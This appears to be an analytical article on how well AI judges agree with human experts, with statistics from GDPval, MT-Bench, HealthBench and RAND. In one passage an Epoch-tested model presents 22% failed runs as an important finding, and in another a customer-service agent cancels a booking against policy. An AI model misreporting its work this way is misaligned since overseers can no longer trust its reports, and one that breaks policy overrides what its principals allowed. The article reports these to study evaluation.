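The judge's agreement rate is 5.1 points below the professionals' 70.8%. Random verdicts would produce most of that 70.8%, and professionals beat chance by only 18.5 points. The judge therefore falls short by about 28% of the professionals' agreement beyond chance.

This conclusion depends little on the assumed mix of verdicts. If two raters use the verdicts in the same proportions, chance agreement on this measure is at least 50%. At 50%, the judge would lose about a quarter, and it would lose more if chance agreement were higher. The calculation would change if the judge's mix were very different from the professionals', which is one reason to publish both mixes.

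A judge that never looks at the work also does surprisingly well on GDPval's measure. In the illustration, a judge that always preferred the human's work would score 0.53 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 59%, and one that always called a tie would score 56%. The real judge scores only seven points higher than the one that always preferred the human's work.

Chance also helps to explain why both kinds of agreement were highest for the weakest AI models. Patwardhan and colleagues attribute this to those models' work being easier to tell from a human's. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons, while GPT-5 won 39%. If 5% of each model's comparisons were ties, chance agreement would be about 75% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-5, so agreement would be higher for GPT-4o even if its work were no easier to judge.

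### MT-Bench and what happens to ties

The idea that automated judges agree with people as well as people agree with each other became popular through MT-Bench, which Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2023 in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. GPT-4 and human experts, most of them graduate students, chose between two chatbots' answers. GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 85% of comparisons, and the experts agreed with one another on 81%.

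Those figures leave out ties. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 66% of comparisons, and the experts agreed with one another on 63%. Leaving out ties makes both figures much higher, but GPT-4 is slightly ahead either way.

Random guessing gives 50% agreement with two options and about 33% with three, but that difference explains only part of the change. GPT-4 achieved 70% of the possible improvement over chance without ties and 49% with them. Ties are often close calls, so dropping them removes many of the hardest comparisons. Zheng and colleagues also counted GPT-4's verdict as a tie if it changed when the two answers swapped places, so the 85% leaves out those pairs too.

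An invented set of 100 comparisons shows how much the rule for ties matters. Two raters pick the same winner in 51 comparisons and opposite winners in nine. Both call a tie in ten, and only one calls a tie in the other 30.

| Rule for ties | Calculation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A tie matches only another tie | (51 + 10) ÷ 100 | 61% |
| A tie against a winner earns half credit | (51 + 10 + 15) ÷ 100 | 76% |
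| Drop any comparison with a tie | 51 ÷ 60 | 85% |

GDPval uses the second rule. Its 65.7% is therefore a weaker result than GPT-4's 66% on MT-Bench, which includes no half credit. The work being compared also differs. An MT-Bench answer is a few paragraphs of text that a graduate student can read in minutes, while a GDPval product may be a spreadsheet or a set of slides that takes an expert over an hour to compare with another. A judge that agrees with people on MT-Bench answers may not agree with them on GDPval products.

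### Judges that prefer their own work

A judge has self-preference if it rates its own output, or output from closely related models, higher than the quality justifies. GDPval's judge is a version of GPT-5, and it agreed less with professionals about work by OpenAI's stronger models. Its agreement with professionals came closest to human-human agreement when the work came from other companies' models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to evidence that models often favour their own responses.

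That explanation is plausible, but lower agreement doesn't show which way the judge erred. A judge that underrated OpenAI's models would also disagree with professionals more often. A direct test would compare the judge's win rates with the professionals'. If professionals preferred GPT-5's work in 39% of comparisons and the judge preferred it in 47%, the judge's rate would be eight points too high. If the judge's rate were only two points too high for an equally good model from another company, the other six points would be evidence of self-preference.

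*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), which OpenAI cites, tested for self-preference more directly. Each model saw two unlabelled news summaries, one of which it had written. In one task it had to pick its own summary, and in another the better one. The researchers averaged the results over both orders, so a habit of choosing the first summary could not explain a preference. An AI judge can recognise its own style, so removing names is not enough to blind it. GDPval's graders may have recognised Grok in the same way.

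To tell whether a model that prefers its own work is biased, researchers need an independent measure of quality, because the work may really be better. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, had such a measure when it tested AI models on its own staff's work. The summary *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) describes scoring AI work on the standards that Epoch applies to employees. One model produced a cluttered chart where an Epoch designer had made a clear one. Another ran an experiment with a faulty setting that left 22% of runs without an answer, then reported those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

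Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models tested on Epoch's tasks met the standard for employees. Researchers could ask the same models to compare their own work with that of Epoch's staff, and check whether they prefer their own even where it scored lower. This preference would matter especially for GDPval, because every comparison there includes a human's work, and a judge that favored AI work would overstate how often AI matches professionals.

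Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which more capable models were no less prone to self-preference and sometimes more so.

### How testers have graded GDPval since

OpenAI lets outsiders submit work to its judge. Inspect Evals is a public collection of AI tests on a UK government code site. According to its documentation, the developers submitted work from GPT-5 with low reasoning effort and received an average score of 47.3%, with a margin of error of 6.2 points. OpenAI's leaderboard lists the same model at 31.9% wins, or 34.6% including ties.

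The judge's score is about 14 points higher than the official one if ties count as half a win. Self-preference could explain some of the gap, since a GPT-5 judge was grading GPT-5. But the developers also gave the model different tools, so its work may have been better. The score also covers 219 tasks, so it must include at least 11 of the 12 that OpenAI marked as ungradable. Separating these causes would require professionals to grade the same submissions.

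Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs GDPval-AA, a version of GDPval that compares AI models with each other instead of with a professional. At first a single judge, Gemini 3 Pro, declared a win, loss or tie, as *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, the company replaced it with a panel of three judges in June 2026 and set the rating of human experts' work at about 1,000.

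Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the current procedure. One judge, drawn from a panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, sees two models' submissions in random order as A and B and picks the better one. Tasks with audio or video always go to the Gemini judge, so the other judges can't offset its preferences on those tasks. After an initial round, the company mostly pairs models with similar ratings, because a close comparison gives more information than one with an obvious winner.

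The company then converts the verdicts into Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. On the usual Elo scale:

expected share of wins for A = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

Ties count as half a win for each side. Equal ratings predict a 50% win rate, and a 100-point lead predicts 64%. Ratings are relative to a fixed point, currently the AI model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1,600, so a high rating shows that a model beats other models but not that it beats professionals.

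Using judges from three companies reduces the effect of self-preference but doesn't remove it. If one judge gave its own company's models nine extra wins per 100 comparisons it judged and the other two were neutral, those models' overall win rate would be three percentage points too high, or about 21 Elo points in a close contest. On the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, the top three models are only ten points apart, at 1,866, 1,857 and 1,856. The stated margins of about 25 points either way account for chance in which comparisons took place, but not for bias in the judges.

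Artificial Analysis also estimates the quality of each judge and allows for it when fitting the ratings. But it bases these estimates on past verdicts in the same test, so they reflect how well each judge fits a common ranking. If all three judges favored long, polished reports more than professionals do, none of them would look unreliable. The company checked a similar panel for self-preference on a separate test of legal work and found little. Judges in that test mark specific criteria as met or unmet, which leaves less room for taste than choosing the better of two submissions.

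*Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) provides some evidence that paired comparisons rank AI models sensibly. On questions with a correct answer, the resulting rankings agreed strongly with rankings by accuracy. Most GDPval tasks have no such answer, so professionals' verdicts remain the natural check. Artificial Analysis doesn't report how often its judges agree with professionals. OpenAI's 65.7% can't be used instead, because it is for a different judge, which compared AI work with human work. Work from two strong AI models may be much more alike, and professionals themselves might agree less often about which is better.

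## HealthBench and RAND: experts check rubric scoring

Professionals who compare two pieces of work for GDPval decide for themselves what makes one better. With a rubric, experts decide much of that in advance by writing a list of criteria for each task. A judge then checks whether an answer meets each one.

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, applies this method to medical advice. OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries to create 5,000 realistic conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. The rubrics contain 48,562 different criteria, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. For example, an answer gains 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and loses 8 for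 recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026, *Does the Citation Matter?*).

### From verdicts to a score

The judge sees the conversation, the answer and one criterion at a time, and returns "met" or "unmet". The verdicts then give a score:

score for an answer = points for all the criteria it meets ÷ total of the positive points

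An AI model's overall score is the average over all conversations. In this invented example, someone with a cold asks whether to take leftover antibiotics, and a physician and two judges assess the same answer.

| Criterion | Points | Physician | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States that antibiotics do not treat viral infections | +7 | Met | Met | Met |
| Lists symptoms that need a doctor | +5 | Met | Unmet | Unmet |
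| Asks how long the symptoms have lasted | +5 | Unmet | Met | Unmet |
| Suggests rest and fluids | +3 | Met | Met | Met |
| Recommends taking the leftover antibiotics | −8 | Unmet | Unmet | Met |
| Score | | 15 ÷ 20 = 75% | 15 ÷ 20 = 75% | 2 ÷ 20 = 10% |

Each judge disagrees with the physician on two of the five criteria. Judge A's mistakes cancel out because it withholds five points that the answer earned and awards five that the answer didn't earn. Both of Judge B's mistakes lower the score, by 13 points in total.

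With real judges, too, accurate verdicts on single criteria don't guarantee accurate total scores. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan and compared nine judges' verdicts with physicians'. Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 5.5 were almost equally accurate on single criteria, with F1 scores of 0.851 and 0.850, but their scores for whole answers were off by an average of 14.4 and 18.7 percentage points, respectively.

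### How OpenAI checked its judge

OpenAI used GPT-4.1 as the judge and collected 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians to check it. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, report that these verdicts cover 29,511 items, each pairing one answer with one criterion. Most items (94%) have verdicts from exactly two physicians.

GPT-4.1's macro F1, averaged over "met" and "unmet", was 0.709. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the check on 3,000 of the items and got 0.707 for GPT-4.1 and 0.681 for physicians measured against one another. *MeditronFO* (2026) tested another judge, Gemma-4-31B, on the full set, where Gemma scored 0.698 and the physicians scored 0.672.

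These comparisons score both the judge and the physicians against the verdicts of individual physicians. Hisada and colleagues' comparison is less even. All nine judges scored between 0.795 and 0.851, well above the 0.756 for two physicians, but that lower figure compares the physicians with each other before any review of their verdicts. The study scored the judges against a standard that physicians had settled after reviewing their disagreements.

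*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) uses a better standard for the physicians. It compares each of three physicians with the other two, and a fourth decides where those two differ. The study accepts a judge if its macro F1 is at or above the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its confidence interval includes their average. The second condition is too easy to meet with a small sample because the interval is wide.

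Physicians agreed with one another more on some HealthBench themes than on others, with macro F1 ranging from 0.57 to 0.73, according to Borgohain and Mariathas. They disagreed on 30% of items about whether an answer sought missing context, and on 19% of items about whether it expressed uncertainty properly. An overall figure of 0.709 therefore doesn't show that GPT-4.1 matches physicians on every theme, since a judge could be better than a typical physician on the easy themes and worse on emergencies.

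### Why macro F1, and what it hides

The physicians marked 77% of the items as met. A judge that marked every item as met would therefore agree with them 77% of the time, almost as often as two physicians agree with each other (about 78%). Percent agreement would hardly distinguish such a judge from a physician. *LiveMedBench* (2026), another medical test, gives this kind of imbalance as its reason for using macro F1.

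The judge that always says "met" has an F1 of 0.87 for "met" and 0 for "unmet", so its macro F1 is only 0.435. Random verdicts in the right proportions would give 0.5. That makes 0.709 less impressive than it looks. If a judge and the physicians mark the same share of items as met, the two statistics have a simple relation:

Cohen's kappa = 2 × macro F1 − 1

On that assumption, GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians slightly more than they agree with one another (kappas of about 0.42 and 0.36), but neither figure is high.

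Macro F1 also ignores points, so a mistake about a 10-point safety criterion counts no more than a mistake about a 1-point detail. Nor does it show whether a judge is too strict or too lenient. In the check on physicians' verdicts, Gemma and GPT-4.1 were only about 0.01 apart. Yet *MeditronFO* reports large differences when the two scored the same AI model, gpt-oss-120b:

| Judge | Full HealthBench | Shared criteria only |
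|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 53.0% | 90.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 59.9% | 84.2% |

Gemma gave lower scores than GPT-4.1 on the shared criteria but higher scores on the full test. Some of the difference may come from the answers, since OpenAI and the *MeditronFO* researchers ran gpt-oss-120b separately. *MeditronFO* compares AI models only using scores from the same judge. The order of the models may be more reliable than their scores, since *MedPsy* (2026) used three judges that differed in strictness and all three ranked its medical models the same way.

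In OpenAI's check, physicians gave verdicts only on the 34 shared criteria, which apply to many conversations, such as whether an answer refers an emergency properly. Most HealthBench criteria apply to a single conversation. In the part of the test that Agnoli and colleagues used, 85% did. These may be easier for a judge to score, because they often name a specific fact, or harder, because they need more medical knowledge. OpenAI could find out by having physicians rate a random sample of them.

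### Mistakes in the rubric itself

A judge can apply a criterion correctly and still produce a wrong score. One HealthBench conversation about chest pain came from Brazil, and its rubric required Brazilian emergency numbers. Hisada and colleagues translated the conversation into Japanese and collected 54 answers from 18 AI models. None of the answers met the criterion, but 48 did after the researchers replaced the Brazilian numbers with Japan's 119.

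They also found faults in the original rubrics. One criterion deducted eight points for correct first aid. Another rubric awarded seven points for advice to stop a medicine and deducted ten for the same advice. If physicians and a judge apply such criteria literally, they will agree perfectly, but the score will still be wrong.

These faults can be hard to see in averages. For 44 conversations that needed no changes, Hisada and colleagues graded identical answers with both the translated and the adapted rubrics. Verdicts changed on 17.7% of the reworded criteria, compared with 7.3% when the judge graded unchanged criteria again. But the average score rose by only 1.8 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

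OpenAI put more work into the rubrics of a later test, HealthBench Professional, released in April 2026. It uses tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT at work, and at least three physicians reviewed each example in three phases, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026). This review should remove many contradictory criteria, but it doesn't test how accurately a judge applies the remaining ones.

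### RAND's test of simple and complex grading

HealthBench's judge checks one criterion at a time. A judge can also read the whole rubric and give a single score, which is cheaper. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a study by the US research organisation RAND, compared this "single-rubric" method with four more elaborate ones. They used four sets of work that people had already graded:

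- 235 argumentative essays by school pupils, which two or three experts had each scored from 1 to 6.
- 48 answers to questions about biology techniques, which three biologists with doctorates had scored.
- 70 attempts by AI agents to order DNA through a supplier's software, which biologists had scored from 0 to 6.
- 596 replies to harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety test, with scores from 0 to 3 for how far the AI complied.

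Because the scales differ, the researchers used a normalized mean absolute error:

normalized error = average gap between the judge's score and the experts' score ÷ length of the scale

An average gap of 0.6 points on a scale from 0 to 6 is a normalized error of 0.10. The table shows results for GPT-4.1, a weaker judge and people without expertise.

| Work graded | GPT-4.1, whole rubric | GPT-4.1, separate criteria | Weaker judge, whole rubric | Non-experts |
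|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.286 | 0.159 |
| Biology answers | 0.120 | 0.144 | | 0.187 |
| DNA orders | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.129 | |
| Replies to harmful requests | 0.098 | 0.235 | 0.346 | |

The study's headline result is that the single-rubric method reduced the error by 9 percentage points (on the DNA orders) to 25 (on the harmful requests). However, the weaker judges in those comparisons, GPT-4.1 nano (a small model) and Prometheus (an older open model trained for grading), also received the whole rubric in one prompt. The reduction therefore shows the benefit of a stronger AI model and provides little evidence about the method.

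Comparisons within one model are better evidence about the method. With GPT-4.1, scoring each criterion separately more than doubled the error on DNA orders and harmful requests but made almost no difference on essays. On the biology answers, three smaller models had lower error when they scored criteria separately. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 0.263 to 0.155, perhaps because it handled long lists of criteria poorly. Rubrics that an AI had rewritten, and prompts that software had tuned on artificial examples, often led to much larger errors. GPT-4.1's error on harmful requests rose from 0.098 to above 0.43 with either.

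None of this shows that HealthBench should stop checking criteria separately. HealthBench's physicians wrote their criteria as separate checks, whereas for the essays and harmful requests, an AI model split a general rubric into parts and software set their weights. All the models in RAND's study are also old, and current ones may perform better with long rubrics or complicated prompts.

### What does beating non-experts prove?

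Dev and colleagues also ran a small pilot with three non-expert graders for each of two datasets. Administrative assistants took a training module and graded 47 essays each. Research assistants who had taken no more than introductory college biology graded all 48 biology answers without training. Both groups used the same rubric as the judge.

On the essays, GPT-4.1's error was 3 percentage points lower than the non-experts', a statistically significant difference. On the biology answers, its reported advantage was 1.5 points, which could be due to chance. A simpler calculation in the study gives a statistically significant 5.3-point advantage for biology. The 1.5-point figure adjusts for differences between graders and starts from a human error of 0.137, although the three people's average error was 0.187, so it seems to compare GPT-4.1 with one of the more accurate graders. With three people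 per dataset, the result depends heavily on who they are.

The researchers estimate that GPT-4.1 costs over a thousand times less than the non-experts, and they recommend using judges to replace or assist them. The pilot gives some support for that, but not for replacing experts, because the experts' scores were the standard for comparison. A judge's scores can be closer to the biologists' than a research assistant's are, and the judge can still make mistakes that no biologist would.

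The researchers would need to know the experts' own error to tell whether the judge is as good as an expert. Three biologists scored each answer, so the researchers could estimate this error by comparing each biologist with the average of the other two. GPT-4.1's error of 0.120 would be more than twice a biologist's if a biologist's typical error were 0.05, but about the same if it were 0.12.

Even as a test against non-experts, the pilot is easier for GPT-4.1 than it could be. It compares the model with one person at a time, but an evaluator who hired three non-experts would normally average their scores, and the average would probably be closer to the experts' scores. Non-experts might also do better if they were trained in biology grading or allowed to look things up.

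### When more than one verdict is reasonable

Suppose an answer must "advise urgent care" to meet a criterion, and it tells the patient to see a doctor today. A physician might think both "met" and "unmet" are fair ratings, but has to choose one. Guerdan and colleagues call this rating indeterminacy.

Unclear cases seem to cause some of the physicians' disagreement in HealthBench. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed on 28.0% of items when the conversation was ambiguous or lacked information, compared with 13.2% when nothing was uncertain. The figure was 13.4% when the only uncertainty was medical, such as a question that research hasn't settled. Clearer conversations might therefore reduce disagreement, though unclear ones explain only about 3% of the variation. Consistent differences in how strict physicians are account for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Since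 no physician rated the same item twice, nobody knows how much of the rest comes from physicians' own inconsistency.

Forcing people to choose one verdict can make a worse judge look better. Suppose a website wants to hide any comment that could reasonably count as toxic. Of 100 comments, 80 are clear and 20 could go either way, and people who must choose call all 20 "not toxic". One judge gets every clear comment right and calls the 20 unclear ones "toxic", as the website wants, so it agrees with people on 80%. Another gets ten clear comments wrong but labels the unclear ones as people do, so it agrees on 90%.

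Now suppose that everyone can select both options where both are reasonable, and that both judges do so for the 20 unclear comments. The first judge now matches people on all 100 comments and the second on 90. The website should choose the first judge, because the website can then hide the unclear comments itself.

Collecting more forced choices would not solve this problem. If 65% of people choose "toxic", the other 35% may think only "not toxic" is right, or may think both are fair. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices cannot distinguish these cases unless the instructions specify what to do when several verdicts are reasonable.

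They recommend writing such instructions wherever possible, for example by adding a "maybe" option for those cases. Otherwise, raters should select every verdict they consider reasonable. For each option, the evaluator then compares the share of people who selected it with the share of the judge's repeated runs that did:

disagreement on one item = sum over the options of (human share − judge's share)²

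If 50% of people consider "toxic" a reasonable verdict and 80% consider "not toxic" reasonable, and the judge's shares are 60% and 80%, the disagreement is 0.1² + 0² = 0.01. An evaluator who already has forced choices can collect both kinds of response for about 100 items and use them to estimate the missing responses for the other items. If only forced choices are available, Guerdan and colleagues suggest using Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare the full spread of human verdicts with the judge's. This statistic heavily penalises a judge that almost never gives a verdict many people chose.

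The final version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, reports experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine AI models. Judges chosen by the usual forced-choice methods performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen by the proposed method. An earlier version, with eight models, gives an example in which Mistral Small was the best judge of toxicity but ranked seventh on forced choices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first on forced choices, but its decisions about which comments to filter agreed with people's 30% less than Mistral Small's did.

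These figures show what could go wrong but don't measure how often it does. The original human raters made only forced choices, so the researchers had to assume how often people who chose one verdict would also have accepted the other. They tried a range of values based on how the AI models behaved. When they assumed that people seldom accepted a second verdict, the judges selected using the best forced-choice statistic were almost as good as those selected using the proposed method. To measure the size of the problem in HealthBench, OpenAI could ask physicians to re-rate a few hundred items and mark every verdict they would accept.

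## Small validation samples in research papers

OpenAI had 60,896 verdicts from physicians to check its HealthBench judge against. Academic teams can rarely pay for that many, so they often check a judge on a few dozen to a few hundred items, then use it to score thousands more. Several 2026 studies illustrate what such small checks can and can't establish.

### Four studies and their human checks

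*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether chatbots encourage unhealthy intimacy or dependence. Claude Opus 4.6 judged whether 26 AI models broke rules such as "don't flatter the user", with 3,147 checks per model and more than 80,000 verdicts in total. A check was included in the test only if Claude found that one of three older chatbots had broken the rule, so if Claude misreads a rule, the mistake affects both the questions and the scores. The ranking of the models hardly changed when GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro did the scoring (a rank correlation of at least 0.96). But all three scorers could share a bias that people don't have, so the test still needs human ratings, which Huang and colleagues also collected.

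*Beyond Third-Person Audits* tested whether chatbots give different advice to users whose names suggest a different gender or social class. Two AI judges scored how technical and how helpful each answer was, from 1 to 5. Five people rated 198 answers, and each answer received three ratings. All 198 came from GPT-4o mini, one of three chatbots in the study, so the human ratings don't directly test the judges' scores for the other two.

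*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) studied what AI models do when a user disputes an answer. Llama 3.3 70B labelled 32,340 replies on four aspects, including whether the model maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced its original claim. One expert labelled 320 of the replies, and a second labelled 100 of those 320.

*Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) describes a field experiment with 388 employees of the retailer Gap. GPT-4o mini graded documents the employees had written with AI help. Eight people, working in pairs, were supposed to give each of 96 documents two ratings, but only 61 received both.

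| Study | Items with human ratings | Human-human agreement | Judge-human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Third-Person Audits* | 198, three ratings each | Lower than judge-human | Spearman 0.56 (technical) and 0.42 (helpful) |
| Alnasser and colleagues, change of claim | 320, of which 100 have two ratings | Kappa 0.54 | Kappa 0.52 |
| Farach and colleagues | 61 with two ratings | Weighted kappa 0.21 | Weighted kappa −0.40 and −0.21 |

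The negative kappas in the last row are puzzling because they would mean agreement worse than chance, but the judge's scores had Spearman correlations of 0.79 and 0.58 with the average human scores on the experiment's two tasks. The judge therefore put the documents in roughly the same order as people did. It also scored them 4.9 points higher on average, on scales with maximums of 22 and 20, but scoring too high pulls weighted kappa towards zero, not below it. Farach and colleagues don't explain the conflict. A mistake in calculating the kappas, such as matching scores to the wrong documents, seems more likely than a judge that ranked the documents backwards.

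### Why averaging flatters the judge

A judge looks better against the average of several people's ratings, as in *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, than against one person's. The size of this effect follows from a formula:

correlation with the average = correlation with one rater × √(k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r))

Here k is the number of raters and r is the correlation between two raters' scores. The formula assumes all raters' scores have the same variance. The average varies less than one rater's scores, but the part the judge can predict stays the same size, so it makes up a larger share of the variance.

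Suppose three raters correlate with each other at 0.50, and a judge correlates with each of them at 0.45, which makes it slightly worse than a person. The judge's correlation with the raters' average is higher, at 0.45 × √(3 ÷ 2) = 0.55. A paper that reports 0.55 for the judge and 0.50 for people therefore makes the judge look better than a person.

Averaging human ratings raises an automated judge's correlation with them most when the raters disagree most. Averaging three raters multiplies the correlation by 1.46 if the raters correlate with each other at 0.2, but only by 1.04 if they correlate at 0.9. Judges therefore gain the most on vague criteria, where human ratings are the least trustworthy.

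The same formula, applied roughly to the audit's rank correlations, gives a threshold for each judge. If two annotators' ratings of how technical the answers were correlated above about 0.44, that judge agreed with a typical annotator less than another annotator did. For helpfulness, the threshold is about 0.31.

Comparing a judge with an average is fine in itself. If an evaluator wants the judge to predict a panel's average score, 0.55 is the right figure to report. The human benchmark has to change to match it. With raters A, B and C, a fair comparison goes as follows:

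1. Set A aside and average the scores of B and C.
2. Correlate A's scores with that average, and the judge's scores with the same average.
3. Do the same with B and then C set aside, and average the three results for the people and for the judge.

| Compared with | Judge | Person |
|---|---|---|
| One other rater | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Average of two other raters | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Average of all three raters | 0.55 | No fair figure, because the person is one of the three |

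The judge's scores must be compared with the same two-person average as the held-out rater's. A judge that correlates at 0.48 with single raters would correlate at 0.59 with the average of all three, above the held-out rater's 0.58. Its correlation with the two-person average would be only 0.55.

Majority votes have the same effect on yes-or-no ratings. Suppose five experts and a judge are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Two experts then agree on 82% of items. The majority of the five is right 99% of the time, so the judge agrees with the majority on 89%, although it is no better than any one expert. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* compared a judge with the combined labels of five experts. On whether proposed laws were valid, the judge had a kappa of 0.82 with the combined labels, while pairs of experts ranged from 0.82 to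 0.91. The judge only matched the pair of experts who agreed least, even with the advantage of combined labels.

### A judge can repeat itself and still be wrong

Running a judge twice costs far less than hiring people, so some papers also report how often the judge repeats its own verdicts. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), a judge assessed 774 AI work sessions eight times each, and a single verdict matched the most common verdict for that session 97.7% of the time. The judge in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) was less consistent. It scored the same outputs three times and gave three identical scores in 214 of 312 cases.

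Repeatability is worth checking, but it isn't evidence of validity. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, showed this using tau2-bench, a test in which AI agents handle customer requests and can change a company's database. The benchmark scores each conversation by comparing the final database with the correct one. Im also had GPT-4.1 mini read the transcripts of 2,160 conversations and mark each one "pass" or "fail". When it judged the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's scoring only 56.2% of the time.

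In nearly all of the disagreements, the judge passed a conversation that the benchmark had failed. This happened in 929 of the 1,007 conversations that the benchmark failed. In one of them, the agent cancelled a flight booking against the airline's rules, but the conversation ended politely and the judge passed it.

Im's counts also help explain the high repeatability. The judge passed about 96% of all conversations, and two unrelated sets of verdicts with that pass rate would match about 92% of the time. The judge's kappa with the benchmark's scoring works out to only 0.07.

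The benchmark's scoring makes mistakes too, so two people labelled whether the agent had handled the request correctly in 120 of the 2,160 conversations. After weighting the sample to represent the full set, Im found that the benchmark's scoring matched their labels in 82% of conversations and the judge matched them in 58%. Marking every conversation as correct would have matched them in 57%.

A stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached 74%, but its verdicts depended on whether it had the company's policy document. The two people had identified 11 conversations in which the agent made a forbidden change to the database. Without the document, Sol passed six of these. With it, Sol failed all 11, but it also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the people considered entirely correct.

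A stable bias can increase repeatability. Norman and colleagues gave judges pairs of answers in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose each position half the time. Qwen 3 8B chose one position about 69% of the time, but its repeatability was 0.992, where 1 is perfect.

Agreement between two judges has similar limits, however large the sample. In *ARE-bench* (2026), a test of AI research skills, judges from DeepSeek and Qwen agreed on 92.76% of 9,874 verdicts, with a kappa of 0.717. The DeepSeek judge marked 17.9% of the items as failed, while the Qwen judge marked 12.0%, so at least one of those rates must be wrong. The researchers plan to collect human ratings next.

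### Sampling error and related items

A small sample also leaves a wide margin of error. For percent agreement on n unrelated items, the usual 95% interval is:

agreement ± 1.96 × √(agreement × (1 − agreement) ÷ n)

The table assumes 80% agreement. For kappa it also assumes that chance agreement is 50%, which gives a kappa of 0.60.

| Items | Percent agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 80%, ± 14 points | 0.60 ± 0.29 |
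| 100 | 80%, ± 8 points | 0.60 ± 0.16 |
| 300 | 80%, ± 4.5 points | 0.60 ± 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 80%, ± 2.5 points | 0.60 ± 0.05 |

With 30 items, a kappa of 0.60 could come from either a poor judge or an excellent one. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many items.

Correlations are just as uncertain. If about 30 of the 61 documents in the Gap experiment belonged to each task, the correlation of 0.79 has an interval of roughly 0.60 to 0.90, and the correlation of 0.58 has an interval of roughly 0.28 to 0.78. Farach and colleagues suggest that the rubric for the second task may separate documents less well, but chance could also explain the difference between the two correlations.

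These intervals are too narrow if some items are related, like the criteria for a single answer. Im's 2,160 conversations came from only 90 tasks, with 24 conversations per task, and a judge that misunderstands a task may get most of its 24 conversations wrong. Statisticians call such groups clusters. The variance grows by a factor known as the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (items per cluster − 1) × correlation within clusters

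Im resampled whole tasks instead of single conversations, to account for conversations on the same task being related. The interval around 56.2% then ran from 49.6% to 62.7%, about 6.5 points either way. Treating the conversations as unrelated would have given about 2 points either way. The variance is therefore almost ten times as large, so the 2,160 conversations provide about as much information as 220 unrelated ones.

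Clustering sometimes has a smaller effect. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* used 892 checks from 135 submissions. Its margin of error for kappa was 0.05 after accounting for clustering, and would have been about 0.04 if the checks had been independent. Researchers can't know the size of the effect in advance, so when they can collect only 100 human ratings, they should spread them over as many tasks as possible.

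### Similar kappas don't show that a judge is as good as a person

In the study of disputed answers, kappa with the first expert was 0.52 for the judge and 0.54 for the second expert. Alnasser and colleagues took this as a sign that the labels were hard for anyone to tell apart, not just the judge. But the margins of error are about 0.08 for the judge and 0.13 for the second expert. If we treat the two estimates as independent, the judge's kappa could be anywhere from 0.18 lower than the second expert's to 0.14 higher.

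The kappas also come from different sets of replies, 320 for the judge and 100 for the second expert. On those 100, the two experts agreed on about 69, and the judge gave the same label as both of them on only 31 of the 69. Even if the judge matched the first expert on all 31 replies where the experts disagreed, it agreed with that expert on at most 62 of the 100, while the second expert did so on about 69. To reach its overall 70.9%, the judge must have agreed with the first expert on at least 75% of the other 220 replies. Unless one of the published figures is wrong, the 100 replies were much harder for the judge than the rest, and a comparison on the same replies would have favoured the second expert.

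The judge mostly had trouble telling a maintained claim from a slightly modified one. When the researchers merged those two labels, and merged "abandoned" with "replaced", both kappas rose to 0.67, and the judge matched the experts' shared label 85% of the time. The study's finding that models kept their claim, modified or not, in about 83% of replies is therefore more trustworthy than the split into 65% maintained and 18% modified.

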